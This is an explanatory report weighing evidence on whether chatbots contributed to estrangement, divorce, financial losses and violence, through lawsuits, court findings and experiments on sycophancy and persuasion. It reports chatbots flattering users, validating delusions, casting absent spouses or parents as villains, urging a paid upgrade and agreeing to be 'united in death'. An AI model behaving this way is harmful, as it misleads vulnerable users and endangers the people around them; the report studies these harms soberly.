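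The log is weak evidence that ChatGPT started the silence. Shamblin's parents themselves say he was avoiding his family because he was stressed about not applying for jobs, and that ChatGPT approved when he confided in it. The reply of 31 May may have contributed, but so may his embarrassment. There is better evidence that ChatGPT prolonged the silence. Shamblin kept mentioning his guilt, which often prompts people to get back in touch, and the quoted replies kept relieving it. He was still able to make contact, since he texted his father on 18 June to say he would call when he was ready, and he might well have sent a two-line birthday message if ChatGPT had suggested one.

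Depression is an obvious alternative explanation for his withdrawal. By Christmas 2024 he had given up cooking and no longer wanted to go to the gym with his father, and a doctor prescribed antidepressants. Depressed people often withdraw from everyone, and by mid-June he was ignoring his siblings too. In July he wrote that he had been using AI apps from 11 in the morning until 3 at night. Using them that much could have isolated him, or he could have turned to them because he was already isolated.

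Shamblin's parents also say that ChatGPT used to behave differently. In January 2024, he told it he was putting off finding a therapist and his father had offered to help. ChatGPT welcomed his father's support and encouraged him to go. His parents attribute the change to OpenAI redesigning the product, which is plausible, but Shamblin's messages had also changed. In 2024 he described a helpful father, and in 2025 he described a phone call that made him panic. A chatbot that simply went along with him would have given both replies. Sending his 2025 messages to the older model, if OpenAI still has it, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

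### Marriages that ended

For the 2025 Futurism article *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, Harrison Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people who believed a chatbot had played a key part in ending their marriage or long-term relationship. Harrison Dupré also reviewed chat logs, messages between spouses and court records, and kept everyone anonymous.

One couple, together for nearly 15 years, almost separated in 2023 but reconciled and had what the husband considered two very good years. Then arguments they had settled long ago came back, and he discovered that his wife had been going over them in long conversations with ChatGPT. The marriage fell apart in about four weeks. When their ten-year-old son texted them from another room to ask them not to divorce, she asked ChatGPT to write the reply. The speed of the collapse supports the husband's view that ChatGPT played a part. But his wife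 may have been unhappy throughout those two years, and the article does not include her account.

In another case, Harrison Dupré obtained a recording of a couple in a car with their two young children. The driver asked ChatGPT to assess her wife's behaviour as if "a million therapists" were weighing in. It answered that most marriage therapists would probably find the wife's responses unfair and emotionally harmful, and it criticised the wife for asking not to fight in front of the children. The recording is good evidence of what ChatGPT produced, but the passenger, not the woman using ChatGPT, had asked for a separation, and she had done so before the recording. The passenger described such scenes as routine, so if ChatGPT contributed to the break, it probably did so by making the marriage harder for her to bear.

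A third marriage ended after a woman's husband brought ChatGPT's opinions to couples counselling. When the counsellor challenged him, he cited the chatbot, and he refused to return after that session. The couple might have divorced anyway, but when he quit they lost the only person in the sessions who challenged him.

Illness makes the chatbot's role harder to judge in some of the other cases. One man's wife had managed bipolar disorder for years before she began using ChatGPT to help with her writing. She stopped sleeping, came to believe that she had contacted a mystical entity, gave up her medication and turned on her husband and mother. A manic episode could explain all of this, including the hours of chatting, though the lost sleep could also have made an episode worse. *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (FlowingData, 2025) quotes a press account in which a woman said her partner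 thought ChatGPT was teaching him to talk to God. He told her he would have to leave if she didn't use it too. These two cases look more like delusional spirals than bad relationship advice.

Nearly all of Harrison Dupré's sources were divorcing, often with a custody dispute, so they had reason to blame something other than themselves. Several said their spouses had accused them of abuse after long sessions with a chatbot, and they denied the accusations. Harrison Dupré concedes that some of the relationships may really have been bad. Like the chatbots, readers of the interviews get only one spouse's account of the marriage.

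Reporters also heard about these cases because the relationships failed. A couple who stayed together after one of them talked to a chatbot would rarely make the news. The Week's *How AI chatbots are ending marriages* does mention one example of the technology being credited with saving marriages, a journalist named Jessie Hewitson who asked ChatGPT for help with her "marital niggles". Divorce is also common, with American health statisticians counting about 670,000 in 2022, excluding five states that don't report them. With so many people using chatbots, thousands of divorces would follow a chatbot conversation about the marriage even if the conversations had no effect.

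OpenAI told Futurism that it was working to make ChatGPT respond with care in sensitive moments, with guidance from experts. In an August 2025 blog post, the company wrote that when a user asks something like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer.

### From a complaint to a break

These accounts suggest how a conversation about a quarrel might end a relationship. The chatbot's only information about the quarrel comes from the user. If it then judges the absent person's character, it can do more damage than by taking sides over one incident. Sharma and colleagues found Claude applying labels such as "narcissist" to people in users' lives. Someone who forgets a birthday can apologise, but a narcissist will presumably stay one, so leaving looks like the sensible response.

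When the user returns with more grievances, the chatbot's earlier verdict affects how both of them interpret the new ones. Shamblin's log seems to contain an example. Three weeks after ChatGPT attributed his panic to a pattern of parental judgement, it described his father's attempts to check on him as an effort "to control the narrative".

Eventually the user may ask the chatbot to write messages to the other person. Sharma and colleagues found users who asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and for how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users regret what they send, and the recipient's reaction can make the conflict worse. One of Harrison Dupré's sources received pages of ChatGPT's text defending her husband's point of view and told him to stop sending it. A husband could easily show the chatbot that reply as further proof that his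 wife won't listen.

This sequence depends on the chatbot siding with the user, which it doesn't always do. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic sampled conversations with about 639,000 users in March and April 2026. It reported sycophancy in 9% of the conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). It also found that one of its newer models, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as the model before it.

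### Experiments on advice about conflicts

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, that tested whether a chatbot's agreement changes how people see a conflict. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 participants.

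The researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that was set up either to validate them or to disapprove. Afterwards, those who had talked to the validating version rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the disapproving one. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour.

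The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people are easier to sway about a dispute they never had. The sense of being in the right rose by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28% and 21%. Participants in these experiments also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had received validation.

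Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and in the live study were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Neither a warm tone nor being told that a human had written the reply clearly changed how much they felt in the right. But the effects of flattery were stronger among people who thought their adviser was objective, and participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". This may be why a chatbot's opinion carries weight in a marriage, since the user takes it for an outside view when it mostly repeats their own.

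These results all concern what people thought and intended. Nobody checked whether participants in the live study later apologised, and nobody measured whether a relationship ended. The researchers also chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people. Being half a point less willing to make up after a minor quarrel is far less serious than refusing to speak to one's parents, though it might matter more if it happened every night for a month.

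It's also unclear what people would have heard without a chatbot. In a letter to *Science* quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that highly rated online comments may be a poor model of real social life, where people also flatter each other. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues defended the comparison with people who have no stake in the dispute, but agreed that no single human baseline is right. It remains unknown what close friends would have said. That matters here because an angry wife without ChatGPT would probably call her sister, who might take her side just as firmly, though the sister has met the husband and isn't available at all hours.

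### Flattery compared with neutrality

The chatbot in the live study either validated or disapproved, so some of the gap could have come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral version, which gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation about a conflict with a flattering version didn't lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral version did.

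This is the best evidence against the idea that flattery turns people against those they quarrel with. It doesn't flatly contradict the earlier result, because people can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval, so even a neutral chatbot may leave users more convinced they are right than a critical one would. The experiments suggest that users would apologize more if chatbots challenged them. They offer much less support for the claim that a flattering chatbot does more damage than a neutral one.

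Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer study that randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent just as much time with others. The study therefore found no sign of the kind of withdrawal that Shamblin's parents describe. However, the chatbots kept no memory between conversations, and the study lasted only three weeks, whereas Shamblin confided in ChatGPT for months.

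### Whether a changed judgement lasts

A chatbot's influence on someone's views is unlikely to end a marriage if it fades by the next morning. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) followed 53 young adults in Hong Kong for about two weeks. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. For four others, they had a conversation unrelated to morality with a second chatbot.

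The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's rating was above the midpoint of five, and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 people who came back after 14 to 16 days, the average rating of the acts it had defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. For the acts it had condemned, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, but that result comes from only 26 people. Ratings of the other scenarios hardly moved. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the shift lasted.

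The sample was small, and the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift on their own. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation, but a larger study should repeat the test and push some people away from the middle. Participants were also judging strangers, whereas a wife has years of evidence about her husband, which might make her harder to persuade or might give the chatbot more material to use. Finally, ChatGPT had no known instructions to turn anyone against a spouse. Still, the study found that a short conversation can alter a moral judgement for two weeks, and that people may not notice the attempt, since they found the two chatbots equally convincing.

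### When the break was a good idea

Some people should end their relationships. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) tests models with a range of questions about breaking up. In one, the user's partner has physically hurt or sexually coerced them. In another, the user rarely feels emotionally supported. Neither advice to wait nor advice to leave would suit both users.

A chatbot doesn't solve this problem by refusing to take a position. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) includes a test question in which a parent of two, who has fought with their partner every day for six months, asks whether to try therapy or separate. A model fails if it only offers sympathy and says the user must decide. To pass, it has to give concrete signs that would favour one choice over the other. OpenAI's stated policy is compatible with this standard if the pros and cons are specific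 enough to be useful.

The same objection applies to the experiments. In the imagined disputes, the forum had already judged the participant's side to be wrong, so a refusal to apologise was probably a bad outcome. In the live study, people described their own conflicts, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may not have been in the wrong.

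To tell whether ending a relationship was wise, a study would have to record the state of the relationship before the user got any advice. Established questionnaires can measure violence and controlling behaviour, and researchers could add a few questions about whether the person was already planning to leave. They would also need evidence from a source other than the participant. The partner's account would be ideal, but contacting a violent partner could endanger the participant, so researchers would often have to rely on a friend the participant names or on existing medical or police records. They could check the chat log for who first suggested ending the relationship and whether the chatbot asked about the other person's side.

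The researchers would then have to follow people for a year or more, including those who stayed. They would need to know who was still in contact, whether each person was safe, how both sides were doing and whether either regretted what had happened.

The total number of break-ups would not show whether a chatbot mostly helped people escape danger or mostly broke up relationships that were not dangerous. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their relationships, and that 100 of them are in danger. One chatbot leads to 45 additional separations, 40 of them among the people in danger. Another also leads to 45, but only 5 are among the people in danger. Researchers could distinguish the two only if they had identified the dangerous relationships before people consulted the chatbot, because anyone they asked afterwards might describe the relationship in terms that came from the chatbot.

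## Have chatbots led people into financial decisions they regret?

Financial decisions should be easier than break-ups to trace back to a chatbot conversation, because bank statements record what someone spent and when. But the recorded sums in the best-documented case are small, and less of the chat log is public in cases where people spent more.

### Allan Brooks

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, asked ChatGPT about the number pi after watching a video about it with his son. Within days he believed he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, "chronoarithmics", in which numbers change over time. He later believed it could break the encryption that protects banks and governments. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reports that the exchange took 300 hours over 21 days and that Brooks had no history of mental illness.

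The conversation turned to money almost at once. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), ChatGPT wrote on 8 May that the theory was worth patenting and that companies, universities and laboratories might license it. Brooks planned to post a patent application the following Monday. He had joked for years about getting rich and hiring a British butler called Lawrence, and he gave the chatbot that name. Although he already wanted to be rich, the plan to make money from the theory seems to have come from ChatGPT.

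The only payment Milton describes is a $275-a-year ChatGPT subscription. Brooks's amended complaint quotes ChatGPT recommending the upgrade because it would "remove friction" and let the two of them work "almost like lab partners". Brooks bought it. This is a clear case of a payment following a chatbot's suggestion, and the money went to the chatbot's maker.

Brooks also used up a week of holiday, and his work suffered. But he kept his job until the end of 2025, when he resigned to take paid work with the Human Line, a group that supports people who have had similar experiences. He had already given up his own recruiting firm, which, according to Futurism, he liquidated during his divorce. His marriage had broken up in 2022, so the conversations of May 2025 are unlikely to have caused the liquidation. In his lawsuit, he alleges "devastating financial" harm and asks for an unspecified sum.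 Damage to his reputation is the most likely source of a larger loss. At ChatGPT's urging, he sent alarming messages to security agencies and cryptographers, some of them through LinkedIn, where a recruiter needs to be taken seriously. His tax returns over the next few years could show whether his earnings suffered, although his change of career would complicate the comparison.

Judging from the log, he seems to have been open to persuasion in either direction. According to the complaint, he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full chats. Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on one conversation, and they flagged about 86% of ChatGPT's more than 200 replies for unwavering agreement. The rate varied between conversations.

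Four old friends, as well as ChatGPT, encouraged Brooks, responding to his screenshots with enthusiasm. Google's chatbot, Gemini, at first replied that if the theory worked he would be a genius on an almost unprecedented level. On 24 May he tried Gemini again, describing the discovery as a hypothetical and asking how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Brooks spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's replies into the other, and by the end he no longer believed in his discovery.

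Brooks thought his first questions to Gemini had been leading, which is probably why the answers differed. A blunt reply from ChatGPT in the first week might have saved him most of the 300 hours. It might also have failed, because he had less reason to doubt then than he did by 24 May, when nearly all the experts he had written to had ignored him.

OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking, as it had in the Shamblin case, and told Milton that it would improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. It had not filed a defence when the article appeared in March 2026. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists his lawsuit in the same coordinated proceeding as the Shamblin family's. Coordination is a procedural step and does not decide whether the allegations are true.

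### Larger losses

Milton reports that Joe Alary, a man in his fifties from Etobicoke, in Toronto, set out to build an operating system that could also be an assistant, therapist and friend, and that his chatbot soon persuaded him he was close to a unified theory of physics. Over five months he spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment. He then hired programmers in the United States, who found only meaningless fragments of code. He had been saving over the same file every day. When he understood this, he deleted everything and wept.

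Like Brooks, Alary stopped believing once something outside the original conversation tested his belief. But his case is harder to interpret, because during those months his therapist told the police that he sounded manic, and he spent time in a psychiatric ward. Mania alone could explain the spending. Receipts could date each purchase, and the chat messages could show whether the chatbot had proposed it or only approved it, but Milton's account includes none of those messages.

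Press reports in 2026 described a larger commitment by a Dutch IT consultant, who put about €100,000 into a venture built around a chatbot. Invoices and transfers could confirm the sum, but not whether he would otherwise have started a different company with the money, as people in his line of work often do, or whether that company would have survived. About a fifth of new American businesses close within a year and about half within five, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Since founders now routinely ask chatbots about their plans, many will fail after receiving an encouraging reply that made no difference.

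Hannah Madden's lawsuit makes the most direct allegation about money. Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes Madden as a 32-year-old who supported herself by working at a technology company and was interested in new-age religion. Her lawyers allege that during 2025 ChatGPT convinced her that she was not human, pushed her to quit her job, and then encouraged her to overdraw her bank account and max out her credit cards. It allegedly told her that her "debt would be wiped out by divine forces". She came out of involuntary psychiatric care deep in debt. According to Fortune, OpenAI said it was reviewing her lawsuit and the others filed that November.

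If Madden was becoming psychotic for other reasons, she might have resigned and overspent anyway. Her lawyers don't say in their summary who first mentioned resigning, or what she had written just before the line about divine forces. But her case would be unusually easy to check, because the bank has the date of every charge, her employer has the date she resigned, and the chat log has the date of every message. If her spending jumped only after ChatGPT promised that the debt would vanish, that would be strong evidence that the promise influenced her. If it jumped before the promise, ChatGPT may have been reassuring her about debts she already had, which could still have led her to borrow more.

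Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports a July lawsuit by a California business owner who allegedly relied on defective confidentiality agreements and other inaccurate advice from ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's terms of use, users should not rely on the service as their only source of facts, as its spokesperson pointed out in the bromism case. Whether ChatGPT left the owner worse off depends on what the owner would have done otherwise. A lawyer would probably have drafted better agreements, but someone unwilling to pay for a lawyer might have copied a free template with the same faults.

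### An experiment with real donations

None of these cases can show how often a conversation changes what people do with their money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this directly, with small sums, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They gave 2,888 people in an online study a £1 bonus and randomly assigned each to one of three text conversations. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. A typical persuasive conversation lasted ten minutes. Afterwards, people could donate any part of the £1.

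| Conversation | People | Extra donation per person, compared with the neutral chat | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional canvasser | 1,019 | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| Claude | 1,528 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |

Claude raised about 15p more per person than the canvassers did, because more people gave something after talking to it and those who gave, gave more. The canvassers had good reason to try, since they earned £140 an hour and could win a prize of up to £1,000.

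Because people were randomly assigned, the experiment shows that chatbots can cause spending that people hadn't already decided on. However, the extra donations from everyone who talked to Claude came to only about £325, and the money was a bonus that people had just received. People who give away 21% more of a pound might not give away 21% more of their savings. Someone emptying a savings account usually has days to reconsider, their bank may ask questions, and often a spouse will notice. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation low-stakes and say that the results may differ when more is at risk.

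In other ways the experiment could understate the danger. Each participant had one short conversation with a stranger, whereas Brooks talked for weeks to ChatGPT, which could draw on what he had told it before. On the other hand, Claude had instructions to raise money, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't have when a user asks about a business idea.

The effect also faded. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect any effect of either kind of conversation on donations. This is reassuring about habits, such as how much someone saves each month, but less so about one-time decisions, such as resigning or transferring a large sum, because the influence has to last only until the person acts.

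The same project's experiments on political opinions may help explain why a bad plan can sound convincing. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner was giving them false information. The AI models wrote almost 300 words per reply, compared with about 54 for expert debaters. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models were no longer more persuasive than the debaters. Brooks, who had no training in computer science, was receiving long technical replies about code he couldn't read. But changing people's opinions doesn't always change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

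### A trial of business advice

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either a standard business guide or an AI mentor on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4. They then tracked the owners' revenues and profits for five months.

On average, the AI mentor made no difference to how businesses performed. But owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand did about 15% to 20% better with it, and those whose businesses had been struggling did about 8% to 10% worse, though the figures vary between versions of the paper. The losses are more worrying than their size suggests, because a struggling business has less to fall back on. Owners could lose money without being deluded, by acting on the wrong suggestions among several plausible ones or by carrying suggestions out badly.

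GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might give better advice. A Kenyan shopkeeper deciding what to stock is also in a different position from a salaried worker deciding whether to resign. The evidence on resignations is mostly individual stories like Madden's, so coincidence is a serious problem. Americans quit roughly 3 million jobs a month. If only 1% of those resignations came after a conversation with a chatbot about quitting, that would be 30,000 a month, and some of those people would regret leaving regardless of what the chatbot had written.

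### Why so few losses come to light

Banks and tax authorities already hold most of the records needed to measure these losses, but a bank can't see the conversation that came before a transfer. AI companies can see the conversations but not the transfers, so Sharma and colleagues could learn of financial losses among Claude's users only when the users mentioned them in the chat. Linking the two kinds of record would require users' consent.

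Nobody has the job of finding out why someone lost money. Doctors treat poisonings and may write case reports, and medical examiners investigate sudden deaths. When someone loses their savings on a failed venture, the bank records a lower balance and the tax office may record a loss, but neither asks who recommended the plan. People are often ashamed of losing money and may not tell their families. American courts are also generally reluctant to award damages for negligence when the only harm is financial, so lawyers have less reason to take such cases. These obstacles may partly explain why the losses that have become public so often involve a psychiatric crisis, which makes it harder to tell what the chatbot contributed.

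Even with complete records, researchers would still have to decide which losses to count. A count of regrets can include sound decisions and miss reckless ones that turned out well, since someone who put their savings into a reckless scheme on a chatbot's advice and got lucky will probably be grateful. Researchers would do better to compare what happened to the savings of people who acted on a chatbot's advice with what happened to those of similar people who never asked one.

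## What part did chatbots play before acts of violence, and what have courts found?

The most thorough examination so far of a chatbot's part in violence took place in a British criminal court, which had to decide how much blame the attacker deserved. Most of the other cases still rest on what one side alleges. Even so, a chatbot's part in violence should be easier to establish than its part in a financial loss, which usually nobody investigates. After an attack or a killing, detectives search phones, psychiatrists interview the attacker, and a court may hear from all of them.

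### Jaswant Singh Chail

Shortly after 8 a.m. on Christmas Day 2021, a police officer confronted 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of December talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika, an app that lets users design an artificial friend or partner.

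He pleaded guilty to three offences, and the judge heard psychiatric evidence over six days before sentencing him. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, gives enough dates to put the conversations in order:

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail conceived the plan, by his own later account |
| February to April | He applied to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, partly to get close to the royal family |
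| September | He searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" |
| 9 November | He bought the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joined Replika |
| 5 December | He told Sarai he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him |
| 11 December | He said he would probably die, and Sarai replied that his purpose was to live |
| 17 December | He told Sarai that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen |
| 22 December | He asked if he could act earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him |
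| 24 December | He said he would die the next day. Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death |

The conversations can't have given Chail the idea of killing the Queen or led him to buy the crossbow, since he had both before he joined Replika. Illness did not give him the idea either, because Hilliard found that he had wanted to kill the Queen before he became psychotic, in September at the earliest, and that his psychosis then centred on what already preoccupied him. Loneliness is a more likely cause of both the plan and the chatbot use. His twin sister had left for university, his grandmother had died, and his applications had been unsuccessful.

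The chatbot may still have made Chail more likely to go through with his plan. Dr Brown, a psychiatrist who treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he was psychotic and particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given. Professor Blackwood, a psychiatrist for the prosecution, did not think he was psychotic, but said the app's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Chail told Brown that being united with Sarai, the chatbot, in the afterlife was quite a big motivation. He expected the guards to kill him, and the chatbot's agreement to meet him after death made that less of a deterrent.

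Sarai may also have helped to stop him. Chail told police two months later that, while hiding in the grounds, he remembered being told that his purpose was to live, so he walked up to the officer. The judge accepted this. Chail faced a long sentence and had a motive to say that he had changed his mind, but a message from 11 December matches what he said he remembered.

He would probably have gone to Windsor even without Replika. He had been looking into the Queen's Christmas plans since September and had practised with the weapon. His journal credits Sarai with telling him that the Queen would be at a castle, but the press had reported on 20 December, two days before he booked his train, that she was staying at Windsor. A more careful chatbot might have made a larger difference than no chatbot. He wrote that he had been lying to nearly everyone except Sarai, so Replika was almost the only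 place where anybody could have learned of the plan and intervened.

Hilliard did not have to decide any of this, because he was judging Chail's responsibility and Replika's maker was not on trial. He found that Chail's responsibility was significant despite the psychosis. He reduced the sentence because of mental disorder and made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. He sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, to begin in hospital, with a further five years on licence.

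### Stein-Erik Soelberg

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that he had a long history of instability, with police reports of drinking and suicide threats going back to 2018. He had posted hours of video of his conversations with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot agreed that people were watching him and plotting against him, and reassured him that he was sane.

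The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* summarises two lawsuits. The executor of Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Soelberg's estate alleges that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI responded to Adams's estate much as it had to Shamblin's parents, calling the situation heartbreaking and promising to review the filings.

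People with psychosis sometimes killed relatives they lived with long before chatbots existed, so the killing alone is little evidence against ChatGPT. How Soelberg came to see his mother as part of a plot matters more. In one exchange that the Journal described, he wrote that she had become angry when he switched off a printer, and ChatGPT suggested that she was protecting a surveillance device. He had brought up the quarrel, but the sinister motive appears to have come from ChatGPT. In another exchange, Soelberg himself accused her and a friend of trying to poison him, and ChatGPT said it believed him. Someone with the full log could tell which kind of exchange came first and which was more common.

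That log is not public. The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that the published conversations contained no discussion of killing his mother or himself, and that her estate said OpenAI had declined to hand over the rest. The unreleased messages could strengthen either side's case.

The two lawsuits also involve different questions of causation. The state case is mainly about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). The answers could differ. In one published exchange, Soelberg wrote of being together with the chatbot in another life, and it replied in kind, much as Sarai had with Chail. That exchange is relevant to his willingness to die but does little to explain why he attacked his mother. On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal case while the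 state case went ahead. He doubted that the state case would resolve everything, and he made no finding about what ChatGPT did.

### A disputed poisoning in North Carolina

James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to murder him, but no court has found that she tried to. Prosecutors charged her in 2025 with attempted murder and food contamination, then dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reports that his lawsuit names both OpenAI and Sam Altman. Press reports date the lawsuit to 5 November 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) lists it among complaints filed on 14 October.

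Gates says that his wife used ChatGPT for work and household questions before she began asking about their marriage, which was heading for divorce. He alleges that the chatbot then acted as an "echo chamber and amplifier" for delusions that he was spying on her and planned to leave her with nothing. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* adds that she allegedly came to believe he was abusive. She allegedly asked about a poison, saying he might use it on her. The complaint includes screenshots of the replies, one of which praised her for asking "for exactly the right reason". Months after a sudden, severe illness, Gates found a handwritten note that listed substances and doses, along with reminders to clear all conversations and log out of ChatGPT.

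OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to law enforcement. Her lawyer did not immediately respond to a request for comment. As with the divorces, the public has heard from only one spouse, and it was he, not a doctor, who called her beliefs "delusions". People going through a divorce often fear for their money, sometimes with good reason.

If she did plan to kill him, she may have falsely claimed to be protecting herself to get answers that ChatGPT would otherwise have refused. In that case she already intended to kill him, and the chatbot contributed information at most. Or she may have believed the claim, and weeks of agreement from the chatbot about her husband could have helped create the intention. The dates and wording of her earlier messages about the marriage might show which explanation is right, if she did not delete them or OpenAI kept copies.

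### Ten accusations

Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* calls the Gates case the tenth homicide that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting in less than two years. Gates is alive, so the count includes at least one alleged attempt as well as killings. The accusations may be wrong, and the count can only include cases where somebody found the conversations and made them public.

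A rate would need a count of all the killings in which a chatbot played a part, divided by the number of people who used one. The first number is unknown, and coincidence alone would produce many killers who happen to use ChatGPT. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that there were 5.8 homicides per 100,000 people worldwide in 2021. If ChatGPT's billion weekly users killed at that rate, with one killer for each victim, they would commit

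1,000,000,000 × 5.8 ÷ 100,000 = 58,000 homicides a year.

Users may well be less violent than average, but even at a tenth of the average rate they would commit 5,800 killings. Most of these killers would have discussed nothing relevant with ChatGPT, though some would have mentioned a grievance, a weapon or a victim. Ten accusations are therefore compatible with ChatGPT having no effect on the number of killings, or with it causing dozens a year that nobody has noticed. Such cases could go unnoticed because police do not always look for chatbot conversations and a victim's family usually can't get access to the killer's account. A 1% rise from 5,800 would be 58 extra deaths, too few to notice in national statistics.

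### What a claimant has to prove

To win damages, a claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. That conduct is usually a careless act or a defect, so the proper counterfactual is a chatbot without the defect, rather than no chatbot at all.

The "but for" test gives an odd result when either of two causes would have been enough. If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, each can say that the other fire would have destroyed it anyway. Partly for this reason, California juries decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Under the state's standard jury instructions, this means a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. In ordinary cases, the instructions also exclude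 conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the "but for" test still applies.

A jury can also divide responsibility between several parties. Its percentages must add up to 100, but shares of causation need not, as the example of smoking and drinking showed. A finding that a company was 30% at fault would therefore be a judgement about blame, not an estimate of how much the chatbot contributed to the violence.

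Finally, someone else's later act may break the chain of causation. If a shop carelessly sells a knife and the buyer commits a murder with it, the buyer's free decision may relieve the shop of liability, even though the murder would not have happened without the sale. But under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a later crime does not protect a defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Liability therefore depends largely on what the company could foresee.

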